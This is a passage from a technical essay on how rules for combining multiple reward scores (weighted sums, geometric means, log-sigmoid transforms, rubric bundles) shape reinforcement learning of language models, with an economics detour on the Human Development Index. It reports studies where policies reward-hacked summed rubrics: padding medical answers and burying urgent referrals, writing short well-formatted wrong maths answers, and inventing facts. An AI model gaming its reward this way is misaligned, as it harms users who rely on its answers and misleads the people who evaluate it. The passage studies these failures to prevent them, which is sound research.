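A designer cannot determine the right $p$ from data. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids picking one by averaging the results for all values from −1 to 1, although that range is also a choice. Fourati considers the minimum too sparse for most purposes, since it changes only when the weakest score improves. This sparseness also hinders training, because GRPO on the minimum gives no credit for better accuracy when all the rollouts in a group have the same low safety score.

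Another way to discourage unevenness is to subtract a penalty from the arithmetic mean. Mazziotta (2024), in *The perfect composite index does not exist*, describes the Mazziotta–Pareto index, which has the formula

$$\text{MPI} = M - S \cdot \frac{S}{M}$$

where $M$ is the mean of one country's normalized scores and $S$ is their standard deviation. The fraction $S/M$ is the coefficient of variation. For a measure of something bad, such as poverty, the penalty has a plus sign.

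The standard version first converts every indicator to z-scores and rescales them to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. An adjusted version uses fixed limits to map each indicator onto a range from 70 to 130. The same penalty produces a different ranking on each of three scales.

| Scale | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, 0 to 1 | 0.700 | 0.605 | 0.629 | A, C, B |
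| 70 to 130, with 0 and 1 as the limits | 112.0 | 111.0 | 109.8 | A, B, C |
| Z-scores with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 | 99.1 | 102.9 | 95.3 | B, A, C |

The penalty equals the variance divided by the mean, so adding a large constant to every score shrinks the penalty. On the standard scale, B loses only 1.5 points for its poor safety, which is too little to cancel its 5.2-point lead over A.

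On the original scale, the penalty has the opposite fault, because raising one score can lower the combined reward. A response with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 gets a reward of 0.081, but if the third score rises to 0.9, the reward falls to −0.021. A policy trained on this reward could therefore increase it by lowering its highest score. Power means don't have this problem, since raising a score never lowers them.

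### Responses that no weights can put first

Suppose response A scored 0.68 on all three evaluators instead of 0.70. Neither B nor C scores higher than A on all three, since B is much less safe and C is worse on accuracy and style. A designer who wants balanced responses might well prefer A. But a weighted sum can rank A first only if some of the weights are negative.

To see why, imagine a policy that produces B 41% of the time and C 59% of the time. Its average scores are 0.6845 for accuracy, 0.7435 for style and 0.6835 for safety, all higher than 0.68. Whatever the weights, the mixture's weighted sum is higher than A's. That sum is an average of B's and C's sums, so at least one of those must also be higher than A's.

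With two evaluators, each response is a point on a chart, with accuracy on one axis and safety on the other. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. As the line slides away from the origin, the last point it touches is the response with the highest weighted sum. If a response lies on the origin's side of the straight segment joining two others, one of those two always has a higher weighted sum. With three evaluators, the line becomes a plane.

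The original A, which scores 0.70 on all three evaluators, can win under some weights. For example, weights of 0.56 for accuracy, 0.04 for style and 0.40 for safety give it 0.700, against 0.690 for B and 0.684 for C. A response with equal scores on all three evaluators can beat B and C only if those scores are above about 0.684. The weaker A scores below that, so a designer can't get a response like it by adjusting the weights.

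Curves of equal geometric mean bend toward the origin and can reach into the dent. The weaker A has a geometric mean of 0.68, higher than C's 0.658 and B's 0.647, with the weights unchanged.

Whether the dent is a problem depends on whether the designer cares only about average scores over many responses. If so, the mixture of B and C is better than A, and the weighted sum gives the right answer. But 41% of users would then get a response with a safety score of 0.30, and the safe responses that other people get don't help a user who is harmed.

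### The dispute over the Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. The index converts each to a scale from 0 to 1, using the logarithm of income because an extra dollar matters less to the rich. It was the arithmetic mean of the three results until 2010, when the UNDP switched to the geometric mean.

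In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez, who was head of research at the UNDP office that produces the Human Development Index, defended its switch from an arithmetic to a geometric mean. He argued that a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic should put more emphasis on health than it did before. Under an arithmetic mean, the value of a health improvement does not depend on how bad health already is. The UNDP's 2010 report also argued that a geometric mean captures how well rounded a country's performance is.

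Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's research group, calculated how much income the Human Development Index treated as equal in value to an extra year of life expectancy. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) objects that the index's new formula greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones. An extra year was worth $0.51 of annual income per person in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, and $5.51 in Liberia, figures also given in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011). In Zimbabwe, a policy that raised average income by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would therefore have raised the country's score. In Qatar, the richest country, an extra year was worth $8,800, according to *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (Ravallion, 2010). That is more than 17,000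 times the value in Zimbabwe, although Qatar's income was only 460 times as high.

The exchange-rate formula explains the result. Let $Y$ be income per person and $L$ life expectancy, with $Y_{\min}$ and $L_{\min}$ as the lower limits of their scales. Under the geometric mean, a year of life is worth

$$\frac{Y \ln(Y / Y_{\min})}{L - L_{\min}}$$

dollars. Zimbabwe's income was $176 and the lower limit was $163, so the logarithm is only 0.077. With a life expectancy about 27 years above its own lower limit, the formula gives about 50 cents. Under an arithmetic mean with the same limits, a year of life would have been worth about 10% of income in every country, or $18 in Zimbabwe.

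Zimbabwe's income score was about 0.01, by far its lowest, so under the geometric mean a small gain in income could make up for a large loss in any other score. The same thing can happen when a reward designer chooses a geometric mean to protect safety, because it gives the most protection to the lowest score, which may not be the most important one. If a response scores 0.60 for safety and 0.01 for style, raising style to 0.02 makes up for halving safety to 0.30.

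Rodríguez replied that such exchange rates follow automatically once a rule makes low scores count for more. In this view, the index measures people's capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to lead a worthwhile life, not their welfare, and the dollar values are huge in rich countries only because extra income adds very little to capabilities there. The effect on Africa was also small, since its average score was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

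Ravallion agreed that the old formula's constant exchange rate was dubious but called the defence a non sequitur, because other formulas also make low scores count for more. Ravallion preferred a formula developed by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which applies a curve with diminishing returns to each indicator and adds up the results. If the curve is a square root, this formula ranks countries in the same order as the power mean with $p = 0.5$.

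Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, goes further and recommends returning to the arithmetic mean. He argues on ethical grounds that an extra year of life should not count for less because the person living it is poor or has had little schooling. He also cites Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country through longevity alone.

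*The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible exchange rates, but the UNDP's has more sensible rankings. UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025) still uses the geometric mean and sets the lower limit on income at $100. Changing only that limit in the formula above would raise the value of a year of life in Zimbabwe from about 50 cents to $3.70.

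The dispute makes little difference to a ranking of countries, because the arithmetic and geometric versions put them in almost the same order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. A reward designer can't assume the choice matters as little, because training can move the policy toward responses that the two rules rank differently.

### Scale and rule are one choice

Taking logarithms turns a weighted geometric mean into a weighted sum:

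$$\log \prod_k x_k^{w_k} = \sum_k w_k \log x_k$$

Ranking responses by one gives the same order as ranking them by the other. "We add up the scores" therefore doesn't fully describe a reward unless the designer also names the scale. Suppose the scores in the running example are probabilities that each quality is satisfactory. A reward model might output a probability, its logarithm, or its log odds, $\log(x/(1-x))$, and a designer could add up any of them.

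| What the designer adds up | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 2.10 | 2.20 | 2.05 | B, A, C |
| Log odds | 2.54 | 5.04 | 3.35 | B, C, A |
| Logarithms | −1.07 | −1.31 | −1.26 | A, C, B |

All three rewards are plain sums with equal weights. Decancq and Lugo, in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, make the general point that weights alone don't determine the trade-offs, because their effect depends on how the components are transformed and aggregated.

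GRPO, however, uses the distances between rewards as well as their order. Suppose three responses have geometric means of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.01. If these are the rewards, the advantages of the first two responses differ by 0.33. If the rewards are their logarithms, the difference falls to 0.08, because the logarithm of the very low third value greatly increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Taking the logarithm of a product therefore keeps the ranking but may remove much of the signal that separates two good responses.

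Products also fail when scores can be zero or negative. In Anand's example, a country scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0. Raising the first score to 0.8 lifts the arithmetic mean from 0.3 to 0.4 but leaves the geometric mean at zero. Negative scores are worse, because two of them multiply to a positive number. Scores of −2, −3 and 0.5 multiply to 3, while three scores of 1 multiply to only 1. Many reward models produce negative scores, so a designer has to transform them before multiplying.

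The usual remedy for zeros is to replace them with a small positive number, called a floor. For its index of gender inequality, the UNDP recorded countries with no women in parliament as having 0.1%. Anand asks why it should be 0.1% and not 0.01%. The choice of floor can change the geometric mean a lot. If a response scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0, its geometric mean is 0.45 with a floor of 0.1, 0.21 with a floor of 0.01 and 0.04 with a floor of 0.0001.

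Fourati's measure is also sensitive to the floor, the small value used in place of a zero. It combines test results in ten areas of ability, and OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 scored zero in one of them, storing long-term memories. GPT-5's arithmetic mean was 58% and its geometric mean was 16%. The geometric mean would have been about 25% with a floor a hundred times higher, and about 10% with one a hundred times lower.

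### The log-sigmoid transformation

The best-known attempt to choose the scale and the rule together is from 2024. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start with reward models trained on pairs of responses. Only differences between such a model's scores have a meaning, so the researchers compare each response with a reference response to the same prompt. They call a response "good" on a quality if a rater would prefer it to the reference, and they transform each reward $r_i$ into

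$$u_i = \log \sigma\!\left(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns the difference into the probability that the response is good. The combined reward is the plain sum of the $u_i$. If raters judge the qualities independently, this sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on all of them.

The worked example compares a balanced response, with a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities, with a lopsided one, with chances of 45% and 99%. When training maximizes reward minus a KL penalty with a weight of 1, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by the exponential of its reward. The exponential of a raw reward difference is the odds that the response is good, so adding raw rewards multiplies the odds. The balanced response has odds of 9 on each quality, which multiply to 81. The lopsided one has odds of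 0.82 and 99, which also multiply to about 81, so training favors neither response.

Adding the transformed rewards multiplies probabilities instead. The balanced response gets 0.81 and the lopsided one 0.45, so training favours the balanced one by a factor of about 1.8. One excellent score can offset almost anything when odds are multiplied, because odds can grow without limit, but its effect is limited here because a probability can't exceed 1.

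On each quality, the slope of the transformed reward is the probability that the response is *not* good. For the lopsided response the slopes are 0.55 and 0.01, so a small improvement on the weak quality counts 55 times as much as an equal one on the strong quality. The slope approaches 1 for scores well below the reference, so if a response is very poor on both qualities, the exchange rate is close to the constant rate that the transformation was meant to replace.

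Designers still have to choose how much each quality matters, but they do it by setting references instead of weights. A lower reference for helpfulness is easier to beat, so further gains in helpfulness stop adding much reward sooner, and training concentrates on harmlessness. When Wang and colleagues trained for harmlessness alone, the reference was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness alone, they used the estimated 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's own responses. When they trained for both, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile.

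The researchers tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They counted a response as a success if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum beat the best of nine weighted sums of raw rewards. It also won when the researchers left the model unchanged and used the rewards only to pick the best of up to 191 sampled responses. This second test is better evidence for the combination rule because the chosen responses still come from the original model, which leaves little room for reward hacking.

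In a separate test on helpfulness, subtracting the reference alone made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid alone gave worse results than the raw reward. Designers who use only one of these steps can therefore expect no benefit.

The independence assumption is a limitation. If a response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities, the chance that it is good on both could be from 80% to 90%, and the scores from separate reward models aren't enough to determine the exact figure.

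The transformation has not replaced the weighted sum. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues described adding or averaging scores as the default for rubric rewards, though they called nonlinear alternatives common. One recent alternative is the reward in *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a weighted geometric mean of four predicted outcomes, including orders and repeat purchases. ByteDance uses it to train a model that arranges products and videos on a shopping page.

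ByteDance applies min–max normalization within each group of rollouts, then a floor of 0.0001. Together, these steps make the reward harsh in a way that neither step would alone. Min–max normalization gives the worst rollout on each outcome a zero, however close the scores are, and the floor raises that zero to 0.0001. With equal weights, a page that is best on three outcomes and narrowly last on the fourth gets 0.1, while a page halfway up the range on all four gets 0.5.

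### The case for letting scores compensate

Designers often want a high score on one quality to make up for a low score on another. A clearer explanation may justify a slightly longer answer, and a user may not mind a blunt tone if the advice is good. According to the handbook, such compensation is acceptable among purely economic indicators, but not when, for instance, economic growth would have to make up for damage to the environment. The failures that worry reward designers come from applying the same trade-off rule to qualities that should compensate for each other and qualities that shouldn't. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for example, easy criteria make up for a missed critical one.

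Sums are also easier to check. Anand notes that the old Human Development Index splits into three contributions that add up to the total, whereas the new one doesn't. With a summed reward, a developer can see that a response gained 0.12 from accuracy and lost 0.05 on style. With a product, the effect of a style improvement depends on the other scores.

Averaging also has a statistical advantage when several scores measure the same thing with error. Suppose three judges rate the same quality, each with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 0.1. The error of their average score has a standard deviation of 0.058. Their lowest score is too low by 0.085 on average, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.075. Adding more judges makes the average score more accurate but makes the lowest score even lower on average.

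The geometric mean is sensitive to errors in low scores. If a judge gives one of three scores as 0.07 when it should be 0.05, the geometric mean rises by 12%. The same 0.02 error on a score of 0.80 raises the mean by less than 1%.

*AdaRubric* (2026) applies this argument to grading AI agents on tasks with many steps. A judge rates each step from 1 to 5 on several dimensions and states its confidence in each rating. The default score for each dimension is a weighted mean of the step ratings that gives more weight to confident ones, and the geometric mean and the minimum are options. *AdaRubric* justifies the default with a standard theorem, which shows that weighting by confidence gives the most precise unbiased linear estimate if a rating's error variance is inversely proportional to the judge's confidence. The paper cautions that real errors have more extreme values than this error model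 assumes. The theorem also requires the confidence values in the formula's denominator, but the printed formula omits them, so if every step were rated 5 with a confidence of 0.5, the average would be 2.5.

A reward can combine scores by different rules at different steps. The current Human Development Index averages two measures of schooling arithmetically before it combines education with health and income in a geometric mean. Benin scores 0.578 for the schooling its children can expect and 0.213 for the schooling its adults have had. The arithmetic mean of the two scores is 0.396, and the geometric mean, which the 2010 version used at this step, would be 0.351. A reward designer could likewise average the scores from three safety judges to reduce noise, then combine the result with a style score under a rule that makes a low safety score hard to offset.

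## What models learn when criteria are added up

In a weighted sum, each criterion has a fixed weight, however hard it is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the study of medical consultation mentioned earlier, includes a rubric for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. It awards 10 points for listing urgent warning signs and 8 for stating that the pain followed a car accident. A model therefore earns almost as many points for repeating what the patient just said as for listing the warning signs, which takes medical knowledge.

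Suppose the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, and all the weights are positive. Raising any $p_i$ by 0.1 then adds a tenth of that criterion's share of the total weight to the expected reward. The quickest way to increase the reward is to improve on the criteria whose probabilities are easiest to raise. The paper's argument is about the reward, and it does not claim to prove that an optimizer will do this.

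The argument also depends on some limit, such as on training time or response length. A response that met every criterion would still earn the most reward, so easy criteria could not crowd out hard ones if the policy had unlimited time to learn and unlimited room to write. In practice, training may last only a few hundred steps, and responses can only be so long. GRPO adds another limit because it learns only from differences in reward within a group of rollouts. If the policy meets a criterion half the time, 99% of groups of 8 rollouts will include some that meet it and some that don't. If the policy meets it 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups will, so the criterion rarely affects an update.

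### The economics of paying for several tasks

Employers face the same problem when they can measure only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests don't measure.

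In the model, a worker divides effort $t_1, \dots, t_n$ among several tasks at a personal cost of $C(t_1, \dots, t_n)$, and the employer pays $\alpha_i$ for each unit of measured output from task $i$. In the simplest case, a unit of effort yields a unit of expected output. The worker then adjusts the effort on every active task until

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial C}{\partial t_i}$$

which means that a little more work would cost as much as it earns. If the cost depends only on total effort, an extra hour costs the same wherever the worker spends it, so the worker abandons any task that pays less than another. An employer who wants two tasks done must pay the same rate for both. If the employer can't measure one of them, that rate is zero.

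Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for a building contractor whose work has one measurable aspect, such as finishing on time, and one that is essential but unmeasurable, such as attention to detail. The best linear contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This result requires that the contractor be willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the client asks. A language model is in a similar position before reinforcement learning, since it already answers medical questions fairly well. Rewarding only some parts of a good answer may draw it away from the rest. The nearest equivalent of a fixed wage is to leave that reward out of training. The comparison is loose, since a model has no wages and no dislike of work, and limits on training steps and response length have to stand in for the limits on the contractor's effort.

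Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the model to AI training. Quality has several dimensions and the evaluators cover only some of them. The policy divides a fixed budget of effort as if it gave each dimension the weight

$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if an evaluator covers it} \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

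where $w_i$ is the dimension's true importance, $r_i$ is its weight in the reward, and $\lambda$ is how far the reward drives behaviour. They prove that a dimension without an evaluator never gets more than the ideal amount of effort and generally gets less. For example, take two equally important dimensions with $w_i = 1$, only one of which has an evaluator, with $r_i = 1$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and quality grows with the square root of effort, the uncovered dimension gets 20% of the effort when the ideal is 50%.

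The theorem is about missing criteria. Wang and Huang also note that some dimensions, such as factual accuracy, take more effort to improve than others, such as formatting. But the policy in their analysis always maximizes a sum, so the analysis can't show whether a different combination rule would help, and finding out would take experiments.

### Coverage up, appropriateness down

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The medical prompts came from RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics with roughly 30 criteria each. The researchers ran GRPO for 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, and repeated the main runs with three random seeds. The model Doubao-mini judged each criterion during training, and the reward was the usual weighted sum, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the results, and the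 researchers checked its rankings against those of GPT-5.6-luna.

The paper reports two scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on the benchmark's question-specific criteria, which resemble the criteria used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria written by practising doctors, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. The doctors' criteria were held out, meaning the training reward never included them.

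Training raised the 4B model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, with the three seeds ending at 24.3, 28.4 and 25.1. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The researchers also retrained the 4B model and tested it every 50 steps on a smaller set of prompts. Most of the drop came early, with appropriateness falling from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first test and to 23.8 by the end.

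The trained 4B model also wrote about four times as much as it had before training. In one HealthBench case, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained model answered in 10,890 characters and met neither of the doctors' two criteria. One of them required that the referral not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. In another response, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters.

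DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both measures, so a difference between judges can't explain why one rose while the other fell. It agrees with doctors' verdicts almost as well as doctors agree with one another, with 0.62 on a balanced measure of agreement compared with 0.65 for the average doctor.

### Changing one part of the training at a time

The researchers then tried several variants of the training. Two kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how the criteria were combined.

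In the first, a language model sorted each rubric's criteria into two to five bundles. A bundle earns the combined weight of its criteria, but only if the response meets all of them. If the criteria in bundle $k$ succeed or fail independently, the value of raising $p_i$ becomes

$$\frac{\partial E[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{W} \prod_{j \in k,\; j \ne i} p_j$$

where $W_k$ is the bundle's weight and $W$ is the total. Suppose four equally weighted criteria together make up 40% of a rubric. Under a sum, going from never meeting one of them to always meeting it adds 0.10 to the reward. In a bundle it adds 0.05 if the policy meets each of the other three half the time, and 0.29 if it meets each of them 90% of the time. An isolated easy criterion is worth little, and the last missing piece is worth a lot.

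The second variant used implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives the response one score for the whole list.

The paper's own method, ProRubric, uses the same bundles but rewrites each one as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause that voids the bundle if, for instance, the response delays urgent care. The table shows results for the 4B model.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length in characters |
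|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Original criteria in bundles | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
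| ProRubric, KL penalty of 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty of 0.04 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

Bundling the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that training on the sum had lost, and the worst of its three seeds scored higher than the best seed trained on the sum. At the 8B model size, it recovered 11.4 points. Both new combination rules also raised coverage slightly, so the gain in appropriateness did not come from the model learning less.

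Changing the weights had no such effect. The researchers tripled the weight of the criteria they considered critical, removed formatting and duplicate criteria from the sum, and penalized needless tests, but appropriateness stayed at 25.3. However, critical criteria were only 13.5% of the total. If all the weights had started out equal, tripling them would have given the critical criteria about 38% of the positive weight, so most of the reward would still have come from other criteria. A much larger increase might have worked better.

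Halving the length limit made responses 42% shorter and barely changed their appropriateness, which is good evidence that padding isn't the whole problem. But the shortened responses were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the experiment didn't test appropriateness at the original length.

With summed criteria, the KL penalty, which holds the policy close to its starting point, restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. A weaker penalty of 0.01 worked much better with ProRubric, keeping coverage 3.9 points above the untrained model's and appropriateness only 6.1 points below. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this range of penalties after seeing the results.

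All-or-nothing bundles were not essential. A version of ProRubric with partial credit for each bundle reached 36.3. A version with a single bundle for the whole rubric reached 36.9 but had lower coverage, probably because all rollouts received the same reward in about two thirds of its rollout groups, which gave GRPO nothing to learn from. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered appropriateness to 34.5, a drop smaller than the difference between ProRubric's own seeds.

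No reward in these experiments brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. One reason is that the bundle scores are still added together. In the car-accident rubric, the four bundles are worth 59 points for recognizing the emergency, 118 for explaining possible causes, 36 for describing the tests to expect and 20 for clear communication. A response that fails to recognize the emergency but passes the other three bundles still gets 75% of the reward. The untrained model's appropriateness score also somewhat overstates the quality of its answers, which are cautious and fail most of the specific requirements.

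Imitation worked better than training on any of the rewards. When the researchers fine-tuned the 4B model on RubricHub's example responses, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubrics, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. The rubrics were therefore good enough to select useful examples, even though training the model to maximize their sum did harm. But the fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on a test of medical knowledge, where ProRubric caused almost no change.

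### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers repeated the comparison in three other fields, using four criteria for appropriateness that apply to any field. The last two columns show how often a judge that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answer to the sum-trained model's, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

| Field | Change under the sum | Change under ProRubric | Untrained preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred, GPT-5.6-luna |
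|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

On writing tasks, adding up the criteria improved the model on every measure in the table. The researchers don't know why, though they suggest that writing policies may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. On dialogue tasks, changing only the combination rule helped about as much as ProRubric did.

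The science results are harder to interpret. Bundling the original criteria or giving one overall score recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so rewriting the criteria seems to matter there. Training on the sum made the science answers more complete but also more bloated, and the two judges disagree almost completely about whether the answers improved overall. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always preferred the trained model's answers, but when it graded redundancy alone, it passed at most 1% of the answers it had preferred.

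The fields also differ in their rubrics. Science questions have an average of 7.5 criteria, some with negative weights, while the other fields have 27 to 32 positive ones. A science criterion may require a derivation, which a response can't satisfy by mentioning the right term. Four fields are too few to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the rubric's form. A test of the rewards before training, in which answers were edited and the change in score recorded, suggests that the form is responsible.

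### Missing criteria as a rival explanation

Four months earlier, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had reported a similar reversal and attributed it to the contents of the rubrics. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, also from RubricHub. Either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B served as the training judge, and a panel of three stronger models checked the results.

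Some of the trouble came from the training judge. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine, while with GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was to accept a criterion with two requirements when the response met only one. Bundling criteria risks more of these errors because it turns many simple requirements into a few compound ones.

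The reversal occurred even with the better judge. After training in medicine with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while those who didn't use it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Without the rubric, the panel also rated each quality from 1 to 7. Completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

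Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. The share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses nearly tripled in length. Responses that met more presence criteria contained more factual claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims hardly varied with the rubric score. The longer answers apparently had more errors mostly because they made more claims.

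The researchers describe this evidence as correlational, and they trained only one seed per set-up. The same reversal appeared, but more weakly, when they tested the model on HealthBench prompts. They connect this to HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to absence criteria. That balance can't explain why the panel's ratings fell less, because neither the training nor the panel's rubric-free ratings used those rubrics.

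Leaving out a criterion against a fault doesn't by itself make the fault more common. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies against two reward models that were equally unable to detect factual errors. One gave higher scores to confident details, and its policies invented facts about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before reinforcement learning. The other gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and its policies left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up. Neither reward model scored responses much higher or lower for accepting a user's wrong suggestion, and the policies' tendency to do so barely changed. The experiment used single reward models, so it didn't test summed rewards, but it suggests that a rubric's lack of a criterion against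 padding matters because so many other criteria reward added text.

### What separates the two explanations

Mahmoud and colleagues suggested two follow-up experiments, one changing the weights of different kinds of criteria and the other adding criteria that penalize specific faults. They always computed the reward as a weighted sum, so their results can't show whether a problem came from the rubric or from the way its criteria were combined.

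*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that adding a criterion helped, while changing the weights, as described above, did not. The added criterion required the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. It carried a large weight, between one sixth and one third of the new total. The table gives appropriateness for the 4B model.

| Combination rule | Original criteria | With the extra criterion |
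|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Including the extra criterion added 6 to 8 points under every rule, and replacing the sum with another rule added 9 to 11 points with or without that criterion. In medicine, both explanations are therefore partly right, and fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. Fixing both recovered a little over 60% of the loss.

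Neither column is a clean test. The extra criterion covers almost the same thing as the doctors' criteria that measure appropriateness, so an ordinary missing criterion would probably be worth less. The training judge also applied it badly, marking it unmet on 54% of the untrained model's answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated about half of a sample of those verdicts unwarranted. Changing the rule to one overall score may also supply some of the missing criteria, because a judge that scores the whole response can mark it down for padding that no criterion mentions. ProRubric's failure clauses supply missing criteria explicitly. Bundling the original criteria word for word is the best evidence about the combination rule alone, and its 8.9 points are close to what the other two rules achieved.

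Errors by the training judge are a third possible cause. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality, $B$ is the judge's bias toward features such as length, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the average of $B$. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the same problem as a growing gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's, and tries to reduce it by leaving out random criteria during training.

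Doubao-mini judged all the medical training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, so the experiments don't measure how much a stricter judge would have helped. Two results suggest that it would have. Doubao-lite, a model from the same family, accepted responses that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected on 27.5% of the doctors' criteria before training and on about 45% afterward. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced their weak judge with the better one, overall medical quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26.

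### When accuracy is one of the criteria

A model can become less accurate at mathematics during training even when its reward includes accuracy and a program checks the answer, so a missing criterion can't explain the failure. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 maths problems with three evaluators. One checked the answer, one checked the format and one checked that the response stayed within a length limit. Each gave up to one point, and the reward was their unweighted sum. Between steps 35 and 40, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined format and length score must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2.

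The policy had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers, which earn two points out of three. Yuan and colleagues also point out that different sets of scores can add up to the same reward, which they call *profile aliasing*. As wrong answers become more common in the rollouts, fewer groups contain a correct one, and GRPO has less chance to learn from the accuracy check.

The length limit gives short answers a particular advantage. A response starts to lose length points after 2,800 tokens, and generation stops at 3,000. A response cut off at the limit gets nothing for length, nothing for format because it never closes the required tags, and usually nothing for accuracy. Suppose long reasoning finishes in time with probability $f$ and is then correct with probability $a$. Its expected reward is about $f(2 + a)$, whereas a short wrong answer always gets 2. Even if long reasoning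 is always correct when it finishes, it has a higher expected reward only if it finishes more than two thirds of the time. On AIME, the hardest of the three test sets, the untrained model's length score was 26%, so it probably finished only about a quarter of the problems in time.

### Weights that follow the scores

Yuan and colleagues propose a method called Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), which recalculates the weights during training. In the maths experiments, each of the $K$ evaluators gets a priority

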